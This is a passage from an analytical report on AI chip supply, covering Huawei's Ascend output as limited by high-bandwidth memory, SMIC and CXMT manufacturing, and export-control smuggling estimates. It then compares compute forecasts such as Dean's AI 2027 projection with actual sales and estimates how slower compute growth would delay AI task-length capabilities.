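| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Foreign memory therefore supports about 43% of Huawei's compute in 2026, and Chinese HBM only 14%.

The figure for the 950PR is a reported production plan, not a count of finished chips. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) still gave it as a target at the end of November. The total matches the number of Ascend chips Huawei expects to ship, as reported by the Wall Street Journal, but both numbers may come from the same plans.

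The smuggling estimate is the weakest part. Epoch AI takes unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assumes that smuggled HBM explains the excess, and converts the excess to memory at $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays an account in which a Shenzhen broker says the price of a unit of HBM3E, the type most accelerators used in 2025, rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If the distributors' prices also rose, the same revenue would represent far fewer stacks.

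### How stockpiles delayed the effect of the controls

Chinese companies stockpiled large numbers of foreign parts before export controls covered them or were effectively enforced. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs with two dies each. It also estimated that China had bought 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs with eight stacks each.

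By the same estimates, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, an increase of nearly 60% in the first year of the memory ban.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and used about 7.6 million of them in production in late 2024 and 2025, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 reduced how much of the stockpile was needed, which left enough for another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, up to two years after the ban.

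Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of two. McGuire's median case is 400,000 chips, while Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, give 805,000. McGuire attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips to SemiAnalysis, but its figure of 250,000 to 300,000 is for the number of 910Cs that CXMT's memory could support in 2026. If 805,000 is right, a million H200s would have given China about twice Huawei's 2025 output, rather than the four times calculated earlier from McGuire's median.

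Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, which is higher mainly because half of those chips use no HBM. Its estimate includes only 750,000 chips with HBM, even counting those that use leftover or smuggled memory, so the prediction looks about right for that kind of chip.

### Logic chips without extreme-ultraviolet lithography

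SMIC makes most of Huawei's logic dies now that the TSMC dies are running out. Export controls prevent it from buying extreme-ultraviolet machines, and its older machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which is too long to print the finest patterns in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits the pattern for a layer among several masks and exposes the wafer once for each. Every extra exposure takes machine time, so wafers take longer to make. Each exposure also has to line up with the previous ones and can add defects, so wafers yield fewer good dies.

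This method also limits how densely SMIC can pack transistors. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC N3 variant that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20% denser than N+3. TSMC is also moving to denser nodes, so Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

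Huawei responded to poor yields by making its dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm², while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². A rough estimate of the benefit can start from Epoch AI's illustrative yield of 70% for a 137 mm² phone die, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, the simple yield formula gives 18% for the 910C's die and 35% for the 950's. A wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller ones, so the number of good dies per wafer would rise from about 14 to about 50.

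The smaller dies give the chip a lower rated arithmetic speed than the 910C. McGuire saw this decline as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier Ascend dies.

But SMIC's problems do not seem to have limited the number of chips in 2026. Patel and colleagues conservatively put its capacity for 7-nanometre and better processes at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. With 50 good dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 80%, all the 950s in the table would need about 54,000 wafers, less than one month's capacity. If SMIC had twice as many defects, the same chips would need about two and a half months' capacity. SMIC also makes phone chips and accelerators for other Chinese designers, but Huawei could still make more dies than it has memory for.

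### CXMT's slow start in high-bandwidth memory

CXMT is the largest maker of DRAM in China and the fourth-largest in the world. DRAM is the ordinary memory in phones and computers. To turn it into HBM, a manufacturer etches vertical holes through the dies, fills them with metal, thins the dies and stacks them. One bad layer or connection can ruin the stack. If each layer in an eight-layer stack succeeds 95% of the time, 66% of the stacks work, but at 85% per layer only 27% do.

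CXMT's yields for HBM3E are about 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to unnamed sources in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. CXMT would therefore need nearly three times as many wafers to make the same number of usable stacks. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

CXMT's HBM production is rising from a very low base. In SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses, CXMT starts 5,000 DRAM wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Much of the 2026 increase comes too late to add to that year's accelerator output, because CXMT reaches 30,000 only in December and it takes about five months to go from starting a memory wafer to a finished accelerator. The late increase and the five-month lag together reduce Epoch AI's estimate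 of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

CXMT could in principle use more of its wafers for HBM. It runs three factories, each with a capacity of around 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. But it needs extra equipment to convert the factories, and ordinary memory is very profitable. CXMT's gross margin on its main business was about 85% in the first half of 2026, so it probably gives up a lot of profit on each wafer it moves to low-yield HBM.

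Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. That many chips would need about 1.2 million HBM stacks, allowing for packaging losses, but Tom's Hardware reported in November that no Chinese company could make HBM in volume. CXMT's HBM3E was reportedly only in risk production. Huawei does sell the 950DT with Huawei-branded memory, but it has not said who makes that memory.

### Why one Ascend 950 has slower memory

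The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies. The 950PR's 128 gigabytes of memory delivers 1.6 TB/s, while the 950DT's memory delivers 4 TB/s. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something like LPDDR, a cheaper memory found in phones, which CXMT could already make in large numbers. A purported photo of the chip supports this, since the memory appears too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage when a model reads the user's input. Suppose a model's 200 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes. To read a 10,000-token input, the chip needs about two seconds for arithmetic at its rated 4-bit speed but only 0.06 seconds to fetch the parameters once, so faster memory would hardly help.

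The speed of generating an answer depends on memory speed, as it does on Rubin, so a single user would get at most 16 tokens per second from a 950PR and 40 from a 950DT. By using slower memory for reading prompts, Huawei can save its scarce HBM for chips that generate answers or train models. This partly answers Patel and colleagues' objection that slower memory is unsuitable for leading models, because the 950PR handles only prompt reading, which depends less on memory speed.

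### Evidence from late 2026

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). He did not say which part was short. Huawei's 910C chip was already sold out in August, according to Liang (2026), *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap*.

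The November US rule on remote access then sent more customers to Huawei. By early December, some companies ordering the 950DT faced a wait until the second half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. The Standard, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to expand production. The delays and price increases seem to reflect a shortage of memory more than a lack of customers.

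Even so, Huawei has sped up its roadmap. At its September conference, it brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). The table shows the plans Tom's Hardware lists, with speeds in quadrillions of operations per second and Rubin for comparison.

| Chip | Planned date | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
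| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Q4 2026 | 17.5 | 35–50 | 19.2 TB/s |

An earlier launch does not mean Huawei can make the 960DT in quantity. Stan relays a report that the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory and that Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they follow export rules. The report depends heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so it is better evidence of how scarce Chinese HBM is than of how much foreign memory gets past export controls.

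Huawei may eventually have an alternative. A February 2027 conference lists a Huawei paper on an HBM design with twice as many data connections as the HBM4 standard. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) cautions that only the paper's title is public, and that outsiders don't know who would make the memory, at what yield, or whether it can be mass-produced.

The chips that customers get can perform better than their H100e ratings suggest. DeepSeek published results in which a 950DT ran a model at 30% to 40% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. According to 聯合新聞網, this is slightly faster than an H200 in Nvidia's published tests, although the 950DT has only half the H200's rated 8-bit speed. DeepSeek and Nvidia ran separate tests, but the result is plausible for work that depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

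Huawei's Ascend chips are less proven for training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

### Will the gap widen or narrow?

McGuire expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia because its best chips will improve more slowly. He calculates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its compute output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. In his median case, it falls to 1%.

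Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM could rise to just under a million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia's output stays more than 20 times Huawei's. The table splits the median gap into two factors that multiply to give the full gap.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
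| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute output | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

The relative gap narrows if one counts only chips with Chinese HBM, but widens if one starts from the 4% figure, which includes stockpiles, smuggling and slower memory. In both cases, the absolute gap grows, from about 22 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028.

Memory is by far the larger handicap in 2026 and still slightly the larger one in 2028, so the table does not show a switch from one limit to another. Nvidia's growing advantage in compute per gigabyte also results partly from its own memory shortage, because Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra will have 256 gigabytes instead of the terabyte in early reports. Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic dies, and SMIC's capacity could become the limit.

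Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would raise Huawei's output but still leave it well below Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11 million H100 equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte.

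Slower memory seems a more likely way to exceed the 1% projection. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap of using such memory again after the 950PR. But the 960PR has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, which suggests Huawei may keep making two versions. unwire.hk describes the 960PR's memory as HBM, and Huawei has not said who will supply it. If this memory is as easy to make as the 950PR's, Huawei could produce many more chips than its HBM supply allows, though mainly for prefill.

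### More factories, larger systems and stacked logic

China is building more memory factories. CXMT's new sites could take it past 600,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that all Chinese makers reach two million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of those wafers for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

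Huawei is adding logic factories too. Patel and colleagues cite reports that the factories they believe Huawei owns could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. However, extra logic dies would not ease the memory shortage.

Huawei mainly tries to make up for its weak chips by connecting more of them. It has deployed over 1,000 SuperPoDs, which each link up to 384 of its 910C chips, according to Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026). An Nvidia rack links 72 chips. The planned 960 SuperPoD would link 4,096 chips and have about the same rated 8-bit speed as 460 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or a little over six racks.

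A larger system can make better use of its chips. Huawei simulated a 100,000-chip cluster and found that replacing eight-chip servers with SuperPoDs multiplied the share of rated speed the cluster achieved by 2.75. But Nvidia's customers already use 72-GPU racks, so the simulation does not show that Huawei would catch up.

Size also makes communication harder. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 GPUs can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei's 8,192-chip design connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the system. Data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links, which can become congested. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but notes that Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to judge them.

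For the 2030s, Huawei is relying on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre in its 2026 phone chip. It aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 without using extreme-ultraviolet machines. China is strong in packaging, and US rules do not cover many of the tools for bonding the layers.

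Large AI dies are much harder to stack than phone dies because both layers have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-layer phone chips would work. At the same defect density, 35% of 400 mm² dies work, so only about 12% of two-layer stacks would, even if the bonding never failed. Each AI stack also produces far more heat than a phone chip. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to release Feynman, which will also use stacked dies, on a much denser process.

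## How much compute do forecasters expect, and how well have they done?

The best-known detailed forecast of AI chip supply, from April 2025, projected that the world's compute stock would grow 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2027. So far it has been too low. Chip designers sold about 14 million H100e in 2025, compared with 11 million in the forecast, and probably around 35 million in 2026, compared with 25 million. Longer-range forecasts show growth slowing, mostly because of limits in chip factories.

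### The forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how much compute they would have. He multiplied two yearly growth rates for new chips, 1.35 for the compute from each unit of silicon and 1.65 for the amount of silicon:

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2.

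This is the growth rate of yearly production, and the stock of everything made so far grows at the same rate. If production multiplies by *g* every year, the stock is always *g* ÷ (*g* − 1) times the latest year's output, or 1.8 times when *g* is 2.25.

The growth factor of 1.35 a year continues a historical trend that Epoch AI measured, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin to have six times the H100's 16-bit speed and 2.4 times its die area. Speed per unit of area would therefore grow 2.5 times in three years, or 1.36 times a year.

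| Year | Silicon (millions of H100-sized dies) | Speed per die (H100 = 1) | Production (million H100e) | Stock at year-end (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1.22 | 11 | 18 |
| 2026 | 16 | 1.64 | 25 | 40 |
| 2027 | 25 | 2.4 | 60 | 100 |

The speed for 2027 is slightly above the trend value of 2.2. Dean expected AI companies to use AI to design their own specialised chips that year.

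### Why packaging and memory set the pace

Packaging capacity and HBM production had each grown about 2.5-fold in 2024, but TSMC had announced only 1.6-fold yearly growth in packaging through 2026, and SK Hynix projected 1.6-fold growth in HBM demand. Dean thought both packaging capacity and HBM production would grow faster than that, doubling each year. He then divided the growth factor by 1.2, because larger packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, and got about 1.65 for both.

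The division by 1.2 is a judgement. Without it, silicon would double each year and compute production would grow 2.7 times a year instead of 2.2.

Wafers looked plentiful. Dean estimated that TSMC made about 2.5 million N5 and N3 wafers in 2023, enough for 70 million working H100-sized dies at 28 per wafer. AI chips used the equivalent of 2 million dies, about 3%. He also cited reports that these production lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. The 25 million dies in his 2027 forecast would take 36% of the 2023 capacity, or about 20% if capacity grew by 15% a year, as he expected.

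Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65 to around 1.25 times a year after 2027. He gives no calculation for the 1.25 figure, but he probably reasoned that AI chip production can grow faster than factory capacity only while it takes wafers from other products. If AI chips used just 20% of the wafers in 2027, though, their production could keep growing 1.65 times a year for more than four years before it used every wafer. A wafer shortage would therefore slow growth straight after 2027 only if phone and PC makers kept most of their wafers.

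The annual growth factor of 1.25 applies to silicon. If chips kept improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, compute production would still grow by a factor of 1.7 a year, and growth in the total stock would slow gradually. Starting from 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, and ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would grow by a factor of 2 in 2028, 1.85 in 2029 and 1.8 in 2030.

### Comparing the forecast with sales

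Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of AI chip sales add up to 5.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for 2024 and 9.7 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Its January 2026 table was incomplete for the fourth quarter. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia's sales for that quarter as 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total, which implies 4.5 million for all designers.

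Epoch AI's estimate of 23 million H100e for 2026 covers only Nvidia. If Nvidia's share stays between 60% and 70%, the total is 33 to 38 million. The table uses 35 million.

| Million H100e | Dean | From Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Production, 2024 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Production, 2025 | 11 | 14.2 |
| Production, 2026 | 25 | about 35 |
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 | 21 |
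| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 | about 56 |

Dean's figure for production in 2025 was 22% too low. He had also overestimated the starting stock of compute, which partly offset this error, so his figure for the stock at the end of 2025 was 14% too low. The starting stock was too high partly because he attributed most of the 800,000 H100e that companies other than Nvidia shipped in 2023 to Google's TPUs, while Epoch AI's data for Google add up to about 190,000.

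The 21 million is also well above the "more than 15 million" that Epoch AI announced in January 2026, before it had complete figures for the last quarter. The largest company could attempt a run of 10²⁸ FLOP once the stock reaches 36 million H100e. If the stock grows 2.25 times a year, that happens in about September 2026 starting from 21 million, instead of about February 2027 starting from 15 million.

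Differences in definition do not explain why the forecast was low. Dean counts only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4, which excludes Nvidia's H20 and some older Google and Amazon chips. Excluding these chips lowers Epoch AI's total by about 12% for 2024 but by less than 1% for 2025. Dean also includes smaller designers that Epoch AI leaves out, so a like-for-like total would be somewhat higher than 14.2 million.

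Another difference is that Epoch AI's sales data compare chips by 8-bit speed, while Dean uses TPP, which can give a higher rating to chips that are especially fast with 4-bit numbers. The B300 counts as 2.5 H100e by its 8-bit speed and 3.4 by its 4-bit speed. Using TPP for both would therefore make the forecast look even lower.

Errors in the sales estimates are a bigger worry. Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon. Epoch AI's sales table lists 2 million Trainium2 chips for 2025, but its other estimate is 1.1 million, which would reduce the year's total to about 13.7 million H100e. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments. Nvidia alone sold about 8.9 million H100e in 2025. Dean thought Nvidia made about 60% of AI compute in 2024, and the same share of his 2025 forecast would be 6.6 million H100e.

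A simple trend line would have done about as well for 2025 and worse for 2026. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Applying that rate to 2024 production gives 17.5 million H100e for 2025 and 58 million for 2026. The comparison unfairly favors the trend line, because Epoch AI fitted it to data that include most of 2025.

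The forecast's target of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 now looks easy to reach. If the stock starts that year at 56 million, it needs to grow by a factor of only 1.8. At a growth rate of 2.25 times a year, it would pass 100 million in September.

### Electricity and the leading company's share

Dean was much further off on electricity. He expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, about half of the 29.6 GW that Stanford's AI Index reports for the end of that year. His figure was low partly because he allowed too little for cooling and other equipment. He assumed 1,000 watts for an H100 in a data centre, while Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, or 1,400 watts per H100.

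His forecast for the leading AI company was closer. He expected its compute to grow 3.4-fold a year and its share of the world's stock to grow 1.5-fold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share grew only about 1.3-fold that year. Chips were more plentiful and less concentrated than Dean expected.

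### More silicon in 2025, faster chips in 2026

Nvidia's sales show which of Dean's two growth rates was wrong. Each Blackwell chip has two dies of about the H100's size, so it counts as two H100-sized dies. By this count, Nvidia sold about 4.0 million dies in 2024 and 7.7 million in 2025. Epoch AI expects 5.9 million chips for 2026, which would contain about 11.8 million dies.

| | Dean, 2025 | Nvidia, 2025 | Dean, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 (estimate) |
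|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in silicon over the year before | 1.6× | 1.9× | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| Speed per H100-sized die (H100 = 1) | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 1.95 |

Dean's forecast for 2025 was wrong about the amount of silicon because it allowed too much for manufacturing difficulty. Before making that allowance, he had assumed a doubling, and Nvidia's silicon grew almost that fast. CoWoS capacity and the HBM market also nearly doubled.

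In 2026, silicon grew more slowly than Dean forecast, but the speed of Nvidia's Rubin chip more than made up for it. Dean had not yet included the details of Rubin that Nvidia announced in March 2025. He estimated the chip at 6 H100e, but its 8-bit speed makes it nearly 9.

The 2026 figures are estimates that depend on how many Rubins Nvidia delivers by the end of the year. Nomura has lowered its forecast to 1.63 million. At 8-bit speeds, those Rubins and 4.3 million B300s come to about 25 million H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's 23 million.

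### Did wafers run short earlier than expected?

Dean wrote that wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production over the following three years, and he was right for 2025. His forecast implied that AI chips would use about 320,000 wafers that year, or 10% of the world's advanced supply. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 12% for the four largest designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes logic wafers as in tight supply since 2023, but AI companies could still outbid other buyers for them.

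By the third quarter of 2026, N3 wafers were in short supply, at least a year earlier than Dean expected. His forecast was late partly because he treated N5 and N3 wafers as a single pool, when spare N5 wafers could not be used to make the new accelerators designed for N3.

He also counted only accelerators, not their companion processors and network chips. At 28 working dies per wafer, the 16 million dies he expected in 2026 would need about 570,000 wafers. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI products would take a share of N3 output equal to about a million wafers that year, not counting any N5 wafers for Blackwell.

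The N3 shortage may have contributed to the slower growth in Nvidia's silicon in 2026, but HBM was also short, and no public data separate their effects. Wafers may matter more in 2027, when AI companies could have few N3 wafers left to take from phone makers.

### Europe 2031 and the limits of lithography

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), written for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that the power of the world's AI data centres will rise from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. In this forecast, growth slows from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times in 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

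The forecast includes a check on whether the machines could support that much compute. It assumes there will be about 700 of them by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could make enough for 390 to 430 GW.

Subtracting the 30 GW that already existed leaves about 340 GW to build, roughly 40% of what the machines could make. The check therefore shows that 370 GW is possible, but not why growth should slow to 1.25 times a year. The slowdown depends on the share of machine time used for AI chips and on shortages of memory and packaging. ASML's planned growth of 30% a year gives the forecast some independent support, because AI chip production cannot grow much faster than that for long once little more machine time can be shifted from other products.

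Europe 2031 measures electricity, so its 1.25 is not the same as Dean's. In the trend Dean uses, chips do 1.26 times as much work per watt each year, so 1.25 times growth in power would mean almost 1.6 times growth in compute. The 21 million H100e at the end of 2025 needed about 1.4 kilowatts each. If efficiency improves by 1.26 times a year for six years, 370 GW would run about a billion H100e, which is about 50 times the compute for 12 times the power.

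Europe 2031 also suggests that the AI Futures Project has lowered its forecast. In 2025 the project expected 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 assumes slower growth, "in line with [the project's] own forthcoming work", which implies about 300 GW in 2030. If capacity then keeps growing by 25% a year, the world will reach 435 GW in late 2032.

An earlier draft of *Europe 2031* predicted that the project would publish its new projections in a scenario called *AI 2030*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the project had published a scenario with a different name, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Nobody seems to have published a successor to Dean's forecast yet that works through each input in the same way.

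### A ceiling set by skilled labour

Negele and colleagues argue that their ceiling of 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034, set by a shortage of skilled people, makes some scenarios of very rapid AI progress less likely. They still think a significant expansion of manufacturing is plausible.

If power kept growing by a factor of 1.25 a year, as in Europe 2031, until the end of 2034, the world's AI chips would have performed about 3 × 10³² FLOP in total, even at full rated speed. That is less than 1/3,000 of the 10³⁶ FLOP ceiling. To reach the ceiling, the stock of chips would have to grow fivefold every year from 2026 to 2034 and end at more than 40 trillion H100e.

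Growth like that is hard to imagine unless AI speeds up factory construction and chipmaking. But AI that could do so might also take over some of the skilled work, which would weaken the limit in the scenarios where it matters.

### Trends or bottlenecks?

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* takes the opposite approach to Europe 2031. It extends past trends and forecasts that exponential growth in training compute, investment, hardware and energy will continue until 2030. Another Epoch AI publication, an article on lead times, predicts that compute growth will slow as companies wait longer for factories and data centres.

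Dean's record is a reason for caution about forecasts based on bottlenecks. He correctly identified packaging and memory as bottlenecks, but suppliers expanded faster than he assumed, and Nvidia got more compute from each die when silicon growth slowed. Suppliers may be less able to exceed forecasts over a longer period, because new lithography machines and factories take years to build.

| Forecast | Main assumptions | Limiting input | Projected growth |
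|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, to the end of 2027 | Packaging and HBM capacity double each year, less a sixth for harder manufacturing; speed per unit of silicon grows 1.35× a year | Packaging and HBM | Stock grows 2.25× a year, to 100 million H100e |
| Dean, after 2027 | AI chips can no longer take enough wafers from other products | Logic wafers | Silicon grows about 1.25× a year; compute production about 1.7× if chips keep improving at the same rate |
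| Europe 2031 | About 700 extreme-ultraviolet machines by 2031, with less than half of their capacity used for AI | Lithography machines | Power grows 2.2× a year now and 1.25× in 2031, reaching about 370 GW |
| Negele and colleagues | Chip factories cannot find enough skilled people | Skilled labour | No yearly rate; more than 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034 is unlikely |
| Epoch AI, *AI 2030* | Past trends in compute, investment and energy continue | None that ends the trend before 2030 | Exponential growth until 2030 |

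## How much would slower compute growth delay AI capabilities?

If AI companies' compute grew half as fast, AI systems would take about 27 months instead of 14 to progress from tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours to tasks that take a working month. This estimate assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as companies get more compute for experiments. If algorithms kept improving at their current pace, the same progress would take about 18 months.

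METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called the system's 50% time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any system doubled about every seven months.

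Halving compute growth here means compute takes twice as long to double. Growth of 4 times a year would fall to 2 times a year, and growth of 2.25 times a year would fall to 1.5 times.

### Why slower compute growth could also slow algorithms

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats the time horizon as a result of effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its value.

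Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If E is the compute for experiments and k is a constant, then

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β.

A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new improvements get harder to find more quickly. If E stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so

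growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E.

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's compute, C and A both grow in proportion to the total. Whitfill and colleagues also infer from past trends that the horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They estimate that doubling training compute alone multiplies the horizon by about 1.4. They also cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI, which would mean compute contributes almost as much through better algorithms as through larger training runs.

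Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. It rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster without more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the calculation, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but that version still leaves out research done by AI.

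In this model, a chip shortage that makes all compute arrive three months late delays capabilities by about three months. A lasting fall in the growth rate delays them more.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, so getting there from 16 hours takes

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the horizon's recent doubling time at about four months. At that pace, 3.4 doublings take about 14 months. If compute growth halves and the horizon's growth halves with it, they take 27 months.

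A milder slowdown would still delay capabilities. If growth in AI companies' compute fell from 2.25 to 1.6 times a year, roughly the global rate that Europe 2031's forecast implies by 2031, each doubling would take about seven months longer and the whole step about two years longer.

METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The example starts at that limit, so nobody can properly check the later doublings until METR has longer tasks.

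### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

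The results roughly fit this prediction. Across 30 data points spanning a factor of about 10,000 in training compute, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups. The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, which was too little to make the best use of the largest one. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

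The test has several weaknesses. It covers only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They measured Llama's horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

More importantly, the test holds algorithms constant. It can show that more training compute lengthens the horizon, but not that researchers need more compute to find better algorithms. The second claim accounts for nearly half of compute's effect in the model.

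### OpenAI's spending plans and the seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of a real slowdown on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly. The forecast assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030.

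With slower compute growth, AI systems would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. This delay is longer because the tasks systems can complete 80% of the time are shorter than those they can complete half the time, so more doublings in task length remain when compute growth slows.

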